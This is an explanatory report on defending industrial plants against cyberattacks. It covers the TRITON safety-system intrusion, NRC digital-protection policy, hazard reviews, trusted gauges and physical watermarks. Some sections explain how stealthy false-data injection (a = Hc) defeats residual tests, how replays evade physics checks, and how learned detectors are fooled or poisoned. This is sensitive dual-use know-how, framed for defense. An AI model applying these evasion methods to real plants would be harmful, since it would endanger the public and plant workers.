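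The case partly supports programmable safety systems, since the controllers' self-checks brought the plant to a safe state. But the self-checks worked because the attackers made a mistake. If the altered logic had passed the check, the plant would have kept running with compromised protection that looked healthy on every screen. The malware could not have affected relief valves, because they are held shut by springs and do not depend on software.

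A physical switch might have prevented the change. Triconex controllers have a key switch that blocks new programs when set to "run," but it was set to "program" at the time of the attack. Dragos wrote in 2017 that the malware used no inherent vulnerability in Schneider's products, while Cisco describes it as exploiting vulnerabilities in them. Schneider disclosed a firmware flaw in January 2018, so Cisco's description is probably more accurate.

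The attackers' purpose is less certain. OT Security Notes (2026), a set of university lecture notes, states that they meant to disable the safety system so that physical damage could follow. That is the obvious reason to alter an SIS, but the shutdown came before any damage. Trend Micro's *New Critical Infrastructure Facility Hit by Group Behind TRITON* reports that FireEye found an intrusion by the same group at a second facility, where it again targeted the operational technology.

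### The US policy on digital protection in reactors

Nuclear regulators have worried since 1969 about identical protective systems failing together. Software made the problem worse because redundant channels often run copies of the same program. Testing can rarely rule out hidden defects. Under the NRC's *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024), an applicant who wants to do so must test every combination of inputs in every possible sequence. A system with 40 on-off inputs has about 1.1 trillion combinations. Testing each combination just once, at a thousand tests a second, would take about 35 years, and testing them in different sequences would take longer.

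The regulator requires diversity, a second means of protection that the same defect is unlikely to affect. The NRC's *Relevant Text from the Staff Requirement Memorandum to SECY-93-087* sets out the 1993 policy. If a common failure could disable a safety function, the plant had to have a diverse means of performing either that function or a different one that gave adequate protection. The diverse means could be non-safety equipment of sufficient quality. The plant also needed manual controls and the independent displays already described.

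In *Expansion of Current Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures*, Dorman (2022) asked the commissioners, on behalf of the NRC's staff, to let applicants justify their defenses with risk calculations, even if that meant having no diverse automatic protection. The commissioners agreed in May 2023. Under the revised policy, which Veil circulated to the staff, an applicant can show that a common failure is not significant to risk, or that other design measures deal with it. The plant must have a diverse backup only if both arguments fail. The commissioners also loosened the requirement for separate displays and controls. Their addition, listed in the NRC's *SRM-SECY-22-0076 Digital I&C Guidance Development* (2023), allows a different approach if the plant's design is comparably safe.

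This makes risk figures more important, but the data behind them are thin. *Reliability Study of Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems in Nuclear Power Plants* (Liu, Ma and Lane, 2026) found 43 digital failures, 20 of them involving software, among 1,580 event reports from US plants between 2016 and 2023. An earlier study it cites found 18 potential or confirmed common-cause failures among 97 digital events. But the records don't consistently show how many devices were in service or for how long, so nobody can turn these counts into reliable failure rates or compare them fairly with those for analog equipment.

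The policy covers only accidental defects, so a low risk figure doesn't show what an intruder might do. But some of its tests also help against intruders. Under the 2024 guidance, diverse parts of a system can't share maintenance tools whose failure could affect them all, which also removes an obvious route for an attacker. The guidance also warns about an emergency cooling system that starts only partly while the display shows a full start. Operators may take longer to sort this out than a complete failure to start.

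A different brand name is weak evidence of diversity. The National Research Council's *Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems in Nuclear Power Plants* (1997) advised the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) not to rely on different programming languages, design teams or vendors, because designs that meet the same requirements can share the same mistakes. When the NRC classified diversity strategies, it gave an analog system alongside a digital one as its example of fundamentally different technologies.

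The rules may loosen further. The NRC's proposed rule *Incorporation by Reference of Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers Standard 603-2018* (2025) treats the 2023 policy as current. But in July 2026 the agency proposed a broad overhaul of reactor licensing that includes more risk-based alternatives to prescriptive requirements, Power Magazine reported.

### Reviewing hazard analyses for attacks

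Refineries and chemical plants already use process hazard analyses to record what could go wrong, what would follow and which safeguards would prevent it. According to *Integrate Cybersecurity into Process Hazard Analyses*, from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), these analyses generally consider only unintentional causes. In *Security PHA Review for Consequence-Based Cybersecurity*, Marszal and McGlone (2019) review the same scenarios with an attacker in mind.

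In the ISA (2016) procedure, the analyst first asks whether someone who controlled the plant's computers could cause a given scenario. If so, the analyst asks whether that person could also defeat each safeguard. Control loops, SIS functions and operators' responses to alarms count as hackable, while relief valves and other mechanical devices do not. One unhackable safeguard is enough to clear the scenario. If there is none, the severity of the consequences determines how much security the control system needs.

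| Scenario in the water pipe | Could an intruder cause it? | Safeguards | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A false pressure value makes the pump run too fast | Yes | Alarm, software interlock | Hackable |
| The same, after the plant adds a relief valve | Yes | Alarm, software interlock, relief valve | Cleared |
| Someone on site closes a hand valve downstream | No | Alarm, software interlock | Cleared |

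A plant can also change the result by adding hardware. In *Security PHA review for analyzing process plant vulnerability to cyberattack*, Marszal suggests pipe that can withstand the pump's maximum pressure, which leaves nothing to trip or test. He also suggests a relief path, and an overload relay that cuts power to the motor when its current is abnormal. His last option is an analog copy of one SIS function, in which a relay monitors the current from an analog transmitter and operates a solenoid valve. On the 0–10 bar pipe, a relay set at 18.4 mA would act at 9 bar.

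The method is quick because it reuses work the plant has already done. Dale Peterson (2019), an industrial security specialist, called the book a short and effective description of the process. According to ISA's *Building a Resilient World*, the international safety standard for process plants, IEC 61511, now requires a security risk assessment of the safety instrumented system (SIS). The ISA publication recommends looking for the same scenarios, where an intruder could cause the event and defeat every barrier.

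In the third row of the table, an intruder who has disabled the alarm and the interlock can wait for someone to close the hand valve by mistake. In the earlier vessel example, disabling the alarm and the SIS raises the accident rate from one in a million years to one in a thousand years, even if the intruder does nothing to start an accident. Without a relief valve, the rate would be one in ten years. Safeguards should therefore be checked even for scenarios that an intruder can't cause.

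The review also treats a relief valve as complete protection, when it may have a 1% or 5% chance of being stuck. The valve may be too small as well, because engineers usually size it for one plausible fault at a time, such as a single pump running against a closed outlet. An intruder can run both pumps, close the outlet and heat the liquid at the same time.

### Spurious trips, bypasses and slow damage

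Plant managers usually complain that interlocks stop production for no reason. These spurious trips can also be dangerous, because shutting down and restarting are among the riskiest things a plant does. The Texas City explosion happened during a restart. Two-out-of-three voting reduces spurious trips but requires three sensors. Programmable systems also trip unnecessarily. Liu and colleagues attribute 19 unexpected reactor trips to digital failures, about 5.6% of all unexpected trips in the period. The NRC's *Operating Experience Data Analysis for Digital Instrumentation and Control System Reliability* reviews an older set of digital failures in which electromagnetic interference was the main cause of spurious trips.

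Interlocks that trip too often tempt people to bypass them, and even short bypasses matter. A relief valve or switch with a 0.01 chance of failure is unavailable 1% of the time on average. If technicians also bypass it for one week a year, that adds 1.9%, nearly tripling the time without protection. Bypassing a hardwired interlock requires going to the cabinet, so remote intruders can't do it, but a forgotten jumper wire may leave no record. A programmable system can log every bypass, though an intruder who controls it could bypass an interlock and falsify the log. A key-operated bypass with a warning lamp and a time limit would guard against both remote intruders and forgotten bypasses.

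Fixed devices are also harder to adjust. A plant may need different limits for startup or for a new product, and changing a spring or rewiring a relay takes longer than editing a number. A related objection, in one NRC document, is that requiring diversity usually means accepting a less reliable second device, like backing up an elevator's steel cable with a Manila rope. The comparison fits less well when the backup only has to guard a fixed physical limit. The pressure that bursts a vessel doesn't change with the product, so a relief valve can guard that limit while the SIS handles the limits that vary. The cost of proving digital systems safe is a fairer complaint. *Strategy for Implementation of Safety-Related Digital I&C Systems* (Thomas and Scarola, 2018) calls that cost a major impediment to replacing aging analog equipment in US reactors, and old analog equipment fails too.

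Slow damage within the limits is harder to prevent. In the pipe whose controller had the rewritten span, the pressure stayed at 8 bar, so a hardwired switch set at 9 bar and a relief valve set at 10 bar would not have acted, even in perfect working order. If months at 8 bar wore out the pipe's joints, operators would see only poor reliability, much as those at Natanz did if Langner is right that the attackers wanted to strain the rotors gradually. Lowering the switch to 7 bar would catch this case but would also cause more false trips, and an attacker who knew the new limit could stay just below it.

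## Using trusted gauges to test the other readings

A few trusted gauges, whose readings the suspected party cannot alter, can expose false readings elsewhere in the plant because physical laws connect the quantities being measured. Someone who falsifies a tank's level reading must also falsify the readings of flow into or out of it, or the level and flow will be inconsistent.

### A mass balance on one tank

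Suppose a straight-sided tank has a cross-section of 100 square meters. Its flow meters show 200 cubic meters of water per hour going in and 150 coming out, so 50 stay in the tank every hour:

rise in level = (200 − 150) ÷ 100 = 0.5 meters per hour

If the display shows a steady level, either at least one of the three readings is false or water is escaping by an unmetered route, such as a leak. A trusted float gauge on the side of the tank helps narrow down the cause. If the float rises half a meter in an hour, the level display is wrong and the flow meters are probably right. If the float doesn't move, the staff should suspect a flow meter or look for a leak.

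This check is worthwhile even when there is no attacker. At Buncefield, comparing the stuck gauge's reading with the flow into the tank would have revealed the fault long before the overflow.

Software can learn such rules from a plant's records. Nijsse, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-Attested Federated Learning*, did this for SWaT, a small working water-treatment plant that researchers use for security tests. Some rules were tank balances like the one above. Others linked pumps to flows, since a running pump should pass roughly its usual flow and a stopped pump none. In one recorded attack, the level reading fell by 1 mm per second while the flow meters showed the tank filling, which violated that tank's balance rule.

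Five rules detected 12 of the plant's 35 recorded attacks, and nine rules detected 20. Nijsse and colleagues counted a stretch of data as suspicious if more than 1% of its five-second readings broke a rule. None of ten stretches of normal operation, each about six and a half hours long, exceeded that threshold. The highest rate among them was 0.5%, so an alarm on every violation would have gone off fairly often.

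The rules missed attacks on stages with too few meters and attacks that stayed within the normal noise. The rules also depend on the kind of plant. On a boiler and steam-turbine testbed, the same software found only three weak balances, which rejected no data, even when it was fabricated.

An alarm also doesn't reveal its cause. *Assessing the Effectiveness of Attack Detection at a Hackfest* (2018) describes an earlier set of physical rules at SWaT that raised no false alarms during normal operation. When a motorized valve stuck, however, the rules raised the same alarm as they would for an attack, which is still useful because operators would want to know about the valve.

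Monitoring the network traffic is a poor substitute for these checks. Hoque, Sharif and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids*, tested a detector on real traffic between control-room and substation equipment. The detector used the timing and type of messages but not their values. It caught 98% of attacks that blocked reports but only 11% of those that changed a value, and it raised about six false alarms per eight-hour shift. Comparing traffic with physical measurements may work better. According to *BALLAST* (2026), Menzel and colleagues did this at a real energy facility and sharply reduced false alarms.

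### False readings that agree with each other

A large plant has many such relations, and engineers write them all in one equation:

z = Hx + e

Here z is the list of readings, x is the list of true quantities that the operators want to know (the state), and e is the measurement error. H is a table of numbers showing how each reading depends on the state. For the tank, the state is the inflow and the outflow. The level gauge supplies a third reading, the filling rate, which is the hourly rise in level times the tank's cross-sectional area of 100 square meters. The two middle columns below are H.

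| Reading | Inflow | Outflow | True value (cubic meters per hour) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflow meter | 1 | 0 | 200 |
| Outflow meter | 0 | 1 | 150 |
| Filling rate | 1 | −1 | 50 |

The software finds the state x̂ that best fits all the readings. It then calculates the residual, z − Hx̂, which is the difference between the actual readings and those expected for that state. If the residual's length (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) exceeds a threshold, the software raises an alarm.

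Suppose an intruder changes only the filling-rate reading, from 50 to 0. The best fit then has an inflow of 183.3 and an outflow of 166.7. Each of the three readings differs from the fit by 16.7, so the residual's length is 28.9. If each meter has a standard error of 2 cubic meters per hour, ordinary measurement errors produce a residual longer than about 5.2 only 1% of the time, so the test detects the falsification. It can't identify which reading is false, because all three differ from the fit by the same amount.

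Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, showed how an intruder could defeat this test. Grid control centers use it to check hundreds of power meters. Let c be the error that the intruder wants to introduce into the estimated state. If the intruder adds a = Hc to the readings, the best fit moves from x̂ to x̂ + c, and the residual becomes:

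(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

This is the same as the residual before the attack, so if the original readings passed the test, the false ones pass too. In the tank example, with c = (−50, 0), the screen shows 150 going in, 150 coming out and a steady level. These readings agree exactly, but the tank is still filling by half a meter an hour.

The intruder has to know H and control enough meters. With m readings and n unknown quantities, controlling any m − n + 1 meters is always enough, which for the tank means any two of the three. A well-chosen group can be much smaller. In a simulated grid with 1,122 meters, Liu, Ning and Reiter found that an intruder usually needed to control 10 meters to put a specific error into one chosen quantity. At the weakest point of their test grids, 4 meters were enough to introduce some error.

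Hoque and colleagues measured the difference in a simulation of a small grid. A detector based on the residual caught 99% of crude falsifications but only 7% of those with the form a = Hc. Its false-alarm rate was about 6%, so it was hardly better than guessing at detecting these. An intruder who knew only part of the grid's layout was easier to catch than one who changed a single reading, because the attempt to make many readings agree left large contradictions.

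### What one trusted gauge adds

An intruder can't change a trusted reading, so an error c can stay hidden only if it leaves that reading unchanged. This requires the gauge's row of H multiplied by c to equal zero. One trusted gauge exposes every other c, except errors too small to distinguish from noise.

For the tank, the true values are still 200 in, 150 out and a rise of 0.5 meters per hour:

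| Trusted gauge | What an intruder can still falsify unnoticed | A false picture that passes the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | Any combination of inflow and outflow, with a matching level | 150 in, 150 out, level steady |
| Inflow meter | Outflow and level together | 200 in, 200 out, level steady |
| Outflow meter | Inflow and level together | 150 in, 150 out, level steady |
| Level gauge | Both flows, by the same amount | 100 in, 50 out, level rising 0.5 meters per hour |
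| Any two of these | Nothing | None |

If the danger is an overflow, the level gauge is the one to trust. An intruder can still misstate how much water passes through the tank, which might matter for dosing chlorine, but can't hide that the tank is filling. More generally, trusted gauges protect any quantity that someone can calculate from their readings alone.

The trusted gauges rule out every hidden falsification only if their rows of H form a matrix with full column rank, meaning that only c = 0 leaves all the trusted readings unchanged. Suppose the plant trusts the inflow meter, with the row (1, 0), and the level gauge, with the row (1, −1). A hidden falsification would need c₁ = 0 and c₁ − c₂ = 0, so c₂ must also be zero. Two trusted meters on the inflow pipe would not be enough, because both have the row (1, 0) and c₂ could be anything.

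*Detecting False Data Injection Attacks on DC State Estimation* reached the same condition for power grids, where protecting a set of "basic" measurements is both necessary and sufficient. This requires at least one trusted gauge per unknown quantity. Hoque and colleagues also simulated a larger grid with 700 measurements and 235 unknowns, so complete protection would take at least 235 trusted meters, about a third of the total. A plant with complete protection could calculate its whole state from the trusted meters and would hardly need the others.

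Protecting only the most important quantities is more practical than protecting all of them. *Graphical Methods for Defense Against False-data Injection Attacks* (2013) lets the operator choose these quantities, then looks for the smallest set of meters that protects them. Finding that set can be slow, and *A Survey of Machine Learning Methods for Detecting False Data Injection Attacks* (2020) describes both exhaustive searches and faster ones that add meters step by step. The software should also take into account which meters are trusted. In simulations for *Detection of False Data Injection Attacks in Power Systems* (2023), adding this information raised the chance of detection by up to 30% at the same false-alarm rate.

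The rank condition assumes the worst case, an intruder who can alter every untrusted meter. Fewer trusted gauges may be enough against a weaker intruder.

### Counting sensors when none is trusted

Engineers at a plant without a trusted gauge can still test its readings if they assume that at most s sensors are false. For duplicate gauges on one pipe, the security index gives a minimum of s + 1 gauges to detect false readings and 2s + 1 to find the true value.

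Secure state estimation extends this count to sensors that measure different things. *Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise* (2015) calls a system k-sparse observable if its state can still be worked out after removing any k sensors. Detecting s false sensors requires s-sparse observability, and correcting them requires 2s-sparse observability. The readings may be taken at different times. For instance, two level readings an hour apart also reveal the net flow.

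In the tank example, any two of the three readings determine both flows, but one alone does not. The plant can therefore detect a single false reading but can't correct it, which is why the residual was the same size for all three meters.

*Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks* (2013) explains that no method can guarantee finding the true state once half or more of the sensors may be false. A trusted gauge removes this limit because it can't be among the false ones, so a single trusted pressure gauge can expose any number of false sensors that measure the same pressure.

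The calculation can also become too slow. The direct method tries every possible group of false sensors, which *Computationally Efficient Safe Control of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (2025) calls a bottleneck for real-time use. There are 15,504 ways to choose 5 suspect sensors from 20, and about 848 million ways to choose 10 from 40. When there aren't enough sensors for a unique answer, the calculation produces a set of plausible states, and a cautious operator would have to act as if the worst of them were true.

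### Exposing a replay

Recorded readings from the same plant pass all these checks, because the flows and levels balanced at the time. When Nijsse and colleagues cut genuine records into blocks and shuffled them, at most 0.36% of the readings broke a rule, mainly at the joins between blocks. That was too few to trigger a rejection.

The best-known remedy is a physical watermark, a small random signal that the plant adds to its own control commands. *DynaMark* (Aftabi, Hanchate and colleagues, 2025) credits the idea to a 2009 paper by Yilin Mo and Bruno Sinopoli. The real process responds to the current signal, while a recording contains only the response to the signal the plant was sending when it was made.

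Suppose the controller sets the tank's inflow to either 195 or 205 cubic meters per hour, choosing at random every minute. A flow meter showing live readings follows these changes to within its error of about 2. If the readings are a replayed recording, they follow an old random pattern, so each minute they have an even chance of being wrong by 10. The chance that the recording matches for five minutes in a row is 1 in 32, or about 3%.

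A smaller signal disturbs the process less but takes longer to work. If the inflow changed by only half a cubic meter per hour either way, the mismatch would be 1 cubic meter per hour, well within the meter's noise, and the software would have to average many readings. *An Online Approach to Physical Watermark Design* (Liu, Mo and colleagues, 2019) treats the choice of signal as a trade-off between detecting intrusions and controlling the process well. Slow processes are harder to test. One minute of the larger signal changes the tank's level by less than a millimeter, which an ordinary level gauge wouldn't show.

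Aftabi and colleagues tried to reduce this drawback with software that keeps the signal weak in normal running and strengthens it when the readings look suspicious. They tested it on a real stepper motor, with the alarm threshold set for a false-alarm rate of 0.5%. During a replay, the software identified the attack with certainty within five samples. *Dynamic Watermarking and Action-Conditioned Latent Dynamics for Secure Vision-Based Controllers* (2026) reports a larger test, in which the attack replaced the camera images guiding a robot arm with recorded ones. The detector caught 29 of 30 replays with the watermark, with a median delay of 1.23 seconds, and none without it. The results are encouraging, but a motor and a robot arm respond much faster than most equipment in a refinery or waterworks.

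The random signal, or watermark, has to stay secret because an intruder who can read the commands and has a good model of the plant can calculate the expected response and send it to the display. At Natanz, the 21-second loop of recorded signals would not have responded to a watermark, but the attackers controlled the PLC that would have issued it and could have disabled the check. A separate device should generate the watermark and compare the plant's response with the expected one.

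A plant can also choose its test signal. In *Zonotope-Based Active Exposure of Stealthy Deception Attacks in Sensor-Fusion Systems* (2026), trusted sensors narrow the range of possible true states. The controller then applies a limited input designed to push the falsified readings outside that range.

### Recognizing a sensor by its noise

Another approach identifies each sensor by the small random errors in its readings. These errors differ even between two sensors of the same model because of tiny variations in manufacturing. Ahmed, Mathur and Ochoa (2017), in *NoiSense*, trained software to recognize 44 sensors, some from two water testbeds and some cheap ones in a laboratory. It identified the right sensor 90% to 99% of the time, depending on the type of sensor. The error patterns of the water-treatment plant's level sensors lasted throughout the six-month study.

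Checking a sensor's noise can reveal that someone has swapped the sensor or is sending invented values that lack the right noise. It can't detect a replay of earlier readings, because the recording includes the noise. Ahmed and colleagues therefore proposed briefly disturbing the signal that reaches the sensor, at a moment the intruder can't predict, and checking that the reading responds.

The software could also raise many false alarms. It recognized 20 of the laboratory sensors with 96.4% accuracy, using two minutes of data at a time. A day has 720 two-minute periods, so if every misidentification raised an alarm, each sensor would cause about 26 false alarms a day. The fingerprints for level sensors came from still water. *Checking is Believing* (2018) describes a related method that includes noise from the process, such as water sloshing in a tank, but warns that background noise in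 a plant can interfere with it.

### Noise, slow changes and imperfect models

All these tests need a tolerance, and an intruder can avoid detection by keeping false readings within it. With the tank's 1% false-alarm threshold, the three readings have to disagree by about 9 cubic meters per hour to set off the alarm, if the meters are otherwise exact. If an intruder understates the filling rate by 5 cubic meters per hour, a single test has about a 13% chance of detecting it, and after ten hours the water is half a meter higher than the screen shows.

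Averaging the mismatch over a day reduces the meters' random errors but not their steady ones, so it may not expose the intruder. An inflow meter that reads 2% high creates a permanent mismatch of 4 cubic meters per hour, and software that learns from past data will treat it as normal. The trusted level gauge is more useful here than better statistics, because the gap between its reading and the displayed level keeps growing until anyone can see it.

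Hoque and colleagues tested slow falsifications on their simulated grids, using false readings that the residual test could not detect. One detector looked for sudden changes in the estimated state. Another compared the state with the patterns of normal operation, since the loads on a grid push it into a fairly small range of combinations. The intruder shifted one voltage angle a little at each step:

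| Grid and speed of the false shift | Detected by the sudden-change test | Detected by the normal-pattern test |
|---|---|---|
| Small grid, 0.05° per step | 60% | 100% |
| Small grid, 0.02° per step | 10% | 100% |
| Large grid, 0.05° per step | 82% | 100% |
| Large grid, 0.02° per step | 14% | 48% |
| False alarms, small grid | 4.5% | 5.3% |
| False alarms, large grid | 6.7% | 1.1% |

Some tests can detect the a = Hc attack even though the residual test cannot. The normal-pattern test did much better, though on the larger grid it missed about half of the slowest attacks. An intruder who coordinates the false readings to resemble ordinary operation could evade it even more often. The test could presumably also raise a false alarm when the readings are accurate but unusual, such as on the first day of a new production schedule.

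The false-alarm rates are high for a control room. A test that runs once an hour with a 5% false-alarm rate would give more than one false alarm a day, and operators who get false alarms every day will stop responding to them.

Errors in the model of the plant have a similar effect. If the records give the tank's cross-section as 110 square meters, the software converts a true filling rate of 50 into 55 and finds a mismatch that isn't there. Some methods tolerate such errors reasonably well. *BALLAST* cites work by Homaei and colleagues in which a detector based on conservation laws coped with errors of 15% in the hydraulic parameters. *Design and Detection of Covert Man-in-the-Middle Cyberattacks on Water Treatment Plants* (2025) compared two detectors on a simulated water process at different noise levels. CUSUM, which adds up small deviations over time, needed recalibrating for each level,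 while PASAD needed only a new alarm threshold. Replays are a particular problem in nonlinear plants. *A Nonlinear Incremental Approach for Replay Attack Detection* (2026) shows that a test comparing predictions with readings may miss them unless the plant adds a watermark.

### Attacks on the test itself

A message that all checks have passed can be trusted only if the computer that produces it can be trusted. If the test runs on the SCADA server, an intruder there can raise the threshold, alter H or display the message whatever the result. The trusted gauges don't help if their values pass through the same server on the way to the test.

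Detectors that learn from data have further weaknesses. Hoque and colleagues trained one to recognize false but physically consistent grid readings, then used an optimizer to search for readings that the detector would accept. The detector caught only 26% of them. Retraining it on such attacks raised the detection rate to 53%.

An intruder can also corrupt the data a detector learns from. Nijsse and colleagues simulated ten plants that trained a shared detector without showing each other their records. Three malicious plants labeled recordings of certain attacks as normal in their training data. When the software simply averaged the plants' contributions, detection of those attacks fell by 11.7 percentage points, but the detector's overall score didn't fall. Requiring every plant's data to obey the nine physical rules prevented 82% of the loss, even when the malicious plants adjusted their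 data to fit the rules.

It is safer to compare the readings on a separate computer with its own alarm. This computer should receive the trusted readings over its own wiring and the untrusted ones through a one-way link. Its rules for comparing them should come from the plant's design or from a period when staff checked the readings by hand. If it learned the rules from unchecked readings, an intruder already in the system could have fed it false values.

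A technician can check the flow meters on a single tank without a computer by reading the float gauge at 8 a.m. and again at 10. If the level has risen from 3.2 to 4.2 meters, the tank has gained 100 cubic meters of water, or 50 an hour. If the control room's meters show 150 in and 150 out for the same two hours, at least one of them is wrong.

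## Cyber-informed engineering and its record

Before a plant buys a trusted gauge or a hardwired trip, someone has to decide which physical harm it should guard against and how an intruder could cause that harm. Cyber-informed engineering (CIE) is a US Department of Energy approach to those decisions. It assumes that some cyberattacks will get past the firewalls and uses engineering design to limit the physical damage they can do. Idaho National Laboratory's *Cyber-Informed Engineering Implementation Guide* is written for the engineers who design physical systems. They don't have to become security experts to use it, and it doesn't replace the company's existing cybersecurity standards.

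Gauges and interlocks are only one part of CIE. A utility can also apply it by building a bigger tank, leaving out a remote connection or requiring a supplier to list every programmable part. Engineered controls are physical or design features that prevent or limit a harmful consequence even if an intruder controls the digital system.

### From a wrecked generator to a national strategy

Idaho National Laboratory has studied attacks on industrial control systems for about two decades. In its 2007 Aurora test, researchers wrecked a large diesel generator using only digital commands, three years before anyone discovered Stuxnet. The laboratory published an early description of cyber-informed engineering (CIE) in 2017.

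In 2016, a few months after hackers cut the power in parts of Ukraine, Senators Angus King of Maine and Jim Risch of Idaho introduced the Securing Energy Infrastructure Act. They argued that the blackout would have been worse without the grid's remaining manually operated equipment. Congress passed the Act in December 2019 as part of the annual defense bill. It set up a two-year pilot program in the national laboratories to look for weaknesses in energy companies' control systems and to test analog and nondigital controls, among other ways of isolating the most critical systems. It also created a working group to draw up a national strategy for cyber-informed engineering.

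The strategy, published in June 2022, covers awareness, education, tool development, and the use of CIE in existing and future infrastructure. The working group also published reference designs for grid control systems and a classification of control-system vulnerabilities. The pilot program doesn't seem to have published a trial comparing a substation with analog backups to one without them, so the senators' argument about Ukraine remains plausible but untested.

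The implementation guide followed in 2023 and organized CIE into 12 principles. In 2025 the laboratory added a database of engineered controls and two practical documents. *CIE Analysis Process for Engineered Systems* (Lampe, Ohrt and Smith, 2025) gives a step-by-step method. *Cyber-Informed Engineering (CIE) Guide for States* (Culler, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) is for the state officials who award energy grants and regulate utilities.

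Culler and colleagues suggest that grant reviewers give each proposal one to three points on each principle, for a total of 12 to 36. On engineered controls, a design that relies entirely on digital protection gets one point, and a design with manual overrides or fail-safes for every critical function gets three. States can make CIE mandatory, give it a share of the overall score or award bonus points, as Idaho does for drinking-water grants. But in one example CIE counts for only 5% of the score. If a state converted the 36 points directly into that 5%, an applicant with the worst mark for engineered controls would lose only 2 ÷ 36 × 5%, or about 0.3% of the total score, compared with one that had the best mark.

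### The principles that bear on measurement and protection

Six of the 12 principles affect what a plant measures and how it protects itself. The right-hand column applies them to the water pipe that normally runs at 5 bar.

| Principle | Question for the engineer | On the water pipe |
|---|---|---|
| Consequence-focused design | Which functions must the system keep, and which outcomes must it prevent? | Prevent a burst pipe; tolerate a wrong figure in a monthly report |
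| Engineered controls | What would reduce the ways to attack, or the damage? | A relief valve |
| Secure information architecture | How can we stop people from manipulating important data? | A second transmitter that nobody can re-range remotely |
| Design simplification | Which features could we do without? | Remote access to the pump's controller |
| Digital asset awareness | Where are the digital devices, and what can they do? | A list that includes the transmitter's unused Bluetooth |
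| Planned resilience | How do we keep going even if the worst happens? | A pump that staff can run by hand, and a gauge to run it by |

The other principles concern layers of defense, active monitoring, dependence on other systems, suppliers, control of engineering information, and the organization's culture. The 2026 intrusions into American controllers show why engineering information needs to be controlled. According to the joint advisory AA26-097A, the intruders copied the controllers' project files to their own servers before they altered the programs. A project file holds a controller's program and settings, so an outsider can learn a good deal from it about how the plant works.

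### Starting from the worst outcome

The laboratory also developed a more demanding method, consequence-driven cyber-informed engineering (CCE), for the few functions an organization cannot afford to lose. It has four phases:

1. The organization lists the worst physical events that a cyberattack could cause and ranks them by factors such as the danger to the public, the area affected and the time needed to recover.
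2. Analysts trace everything that the most serious events depend on, including equipment, software, suppliers and people.
3. They work out what an attacker would need to know and reach in order to cause each event.
4. Engineers look for changes that would make the event impossible, or at least much less harmful, and for ways to detect an attempt early.

For a small town's waterworks, the top event on the list might be a town-wide loss of pressure. In the second phase, engineers would look at the pumps, their controllers and the contractor who set them up. In the fourth, they might propose an elevated tank, because gravity keeps up the pressure while the pumps are off.

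The security review of hazard analyses covered earlier starts from accidents the plant has already documented, while CCE starts from what an attacker would want to achieve. That might be something no safety engineer has considered, such as slowly ruining many machines. CCE still depends on the imagination of the people doing it, and it takes a lot of expert time. The evidence for CCE is also hard for outsiders to judge, because companies have good reasons not to publish their worst weaknesses.

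### A battery, step by step

Lampe and colleagues illustrate the ordinary CIE process with a microgrid, a small local grid that can run on its own. The microgrid in their example has a battery and powers a residential subdivision when the main grid fails.

In step A, the engineers define the system's purpose (backup power) and the functions that serve it. The most important function may be unplanned islanding, in which the microgrid separates from the failed main grid without interrupting the supply. Keeping the battery cool is a supporting function. The engineers also list the equipment, from the cells to the inverter that turns the battery's direct current into alternating current.

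Step B lists the data and describes the sequence of operation. A sensor in each battery module sends the temperature to the battery management system as a 4–20 mA signal. The management system compares the reading with a stored maximum. If the reading is higher, the system sends a 12-volt signal to a contactor, which disconnects the module. A network switch links the management system to the battery's controller, the operator display and the rest of the site.

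Step C covers four kinds of manipulation for each operation: a missing message, a false input, an unintended command and a corrupted calculation. For the temperature comparison, the weak point is the stored maximum. If an intruder lowers it below normal temperatures, modules disconnect unnecessarily and the subdivision may have no backup power in a blackout. If the intruder raises it, hot modules stay connected, wear out faster and may go into thermal runaway, in which rising heat generates more heat and can start a fire. An optional second part covers how an intruder could get in, for example with stolen credentials.

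In step D the engineers look for remedies. The physical remedy is a thermostat on or near the module, set 5 to 10 degrees above the normal maximum and wired to the contactor inside the cabinet. The cybersecurity remedy is to remove the link between the battery's network switch and the rest of the site, or to put strong access controls on the management system. The engineers then turn these remedies into requirements. The purchase specification calls for a thermostat set 10 degrees above the maximum, and maintenance staff check its setting every season.

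Suppose the normal maximum is 50°C and the thermostat is set at 60°C:

| Stored maximum | What happens |
|---|---|
| 50°C (unaltered) | The management system disconnects a hot module at 50°C |
| Raised to 90°C | The thermostat disconnects it at 60°C |
| Raised to 59°C | The management system disconnects it at 59°C, after extra wear |
| Lowered to 20°C | Modules disconnect in normal use, and there may be no backup power |

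The thermostat reduces the risk of fire but does nothing about the loss of backup power in the last row. In a second example by Lampe and colleagues, the owner accepts that loss and treats losing the microgrid as the worst acceptable result. The owner adds hardwired relays and an accessible network disconnect so that operators can isolate the microgrid and go back to utility power.

In the seasonal check, maintenance staff are supposed to make sure that the thermostat suits the season and the management system's current maximum. If an intruder has raised that maximum to 90°C, a conscientious technician might turn the thermostat up to 100°C to match. Comparing both settings with a figure on paper would be safer. The thermostat in the example also seems to trip the contactor by sending power to it, and a de-energize-to-trip circuit would be safer.

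Doing all this for every operation would take a long time, so Lampe and colleagues advise engineers to concentrate on the steps where manipulation would do the most harm.

### Ukraine in 2015: closing breakers by hand

On December 23, 2015, intruders got into the control systems of three Ukrainian electricity distribution companies and opened circuit breakers at dozens of substations. About 225,000 customers lost power. At one company, operators watched the intruders move the cursor across the screen and open breakers, and could not stop them.

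At that point the screens correctly showed the breakers as open, so this was not manipulation of view. The intruders then erased control-room computers and corrupted the devices that connected substations to the control centers, so the companies lost both their view and their remote control. They also flooded a call center with phone calls, so customers couldn't get through to report the blackout. Such reports are a crude out-of-band measurement.

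Crews drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand. They restored power within about six hours, but the companies had to run parts of their networks with limited automation for months. The crews didn't need to trust any screen, because they could check each breaker's own position indicator.

This is the best evidence that manual operation can undo a cyberattack, but it comes from favorable conditions. The breakers still worked, crews knew how to operate them, and everyone could tell that the power was off. We can learn little from this case about an attack like Stuxnet, in which nobody knows there is anything to fix.

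The attribution is firm by the standards of such cases. In October 2020 the United States charged six officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, over a series of attacks that included this one, but none has stood trial.

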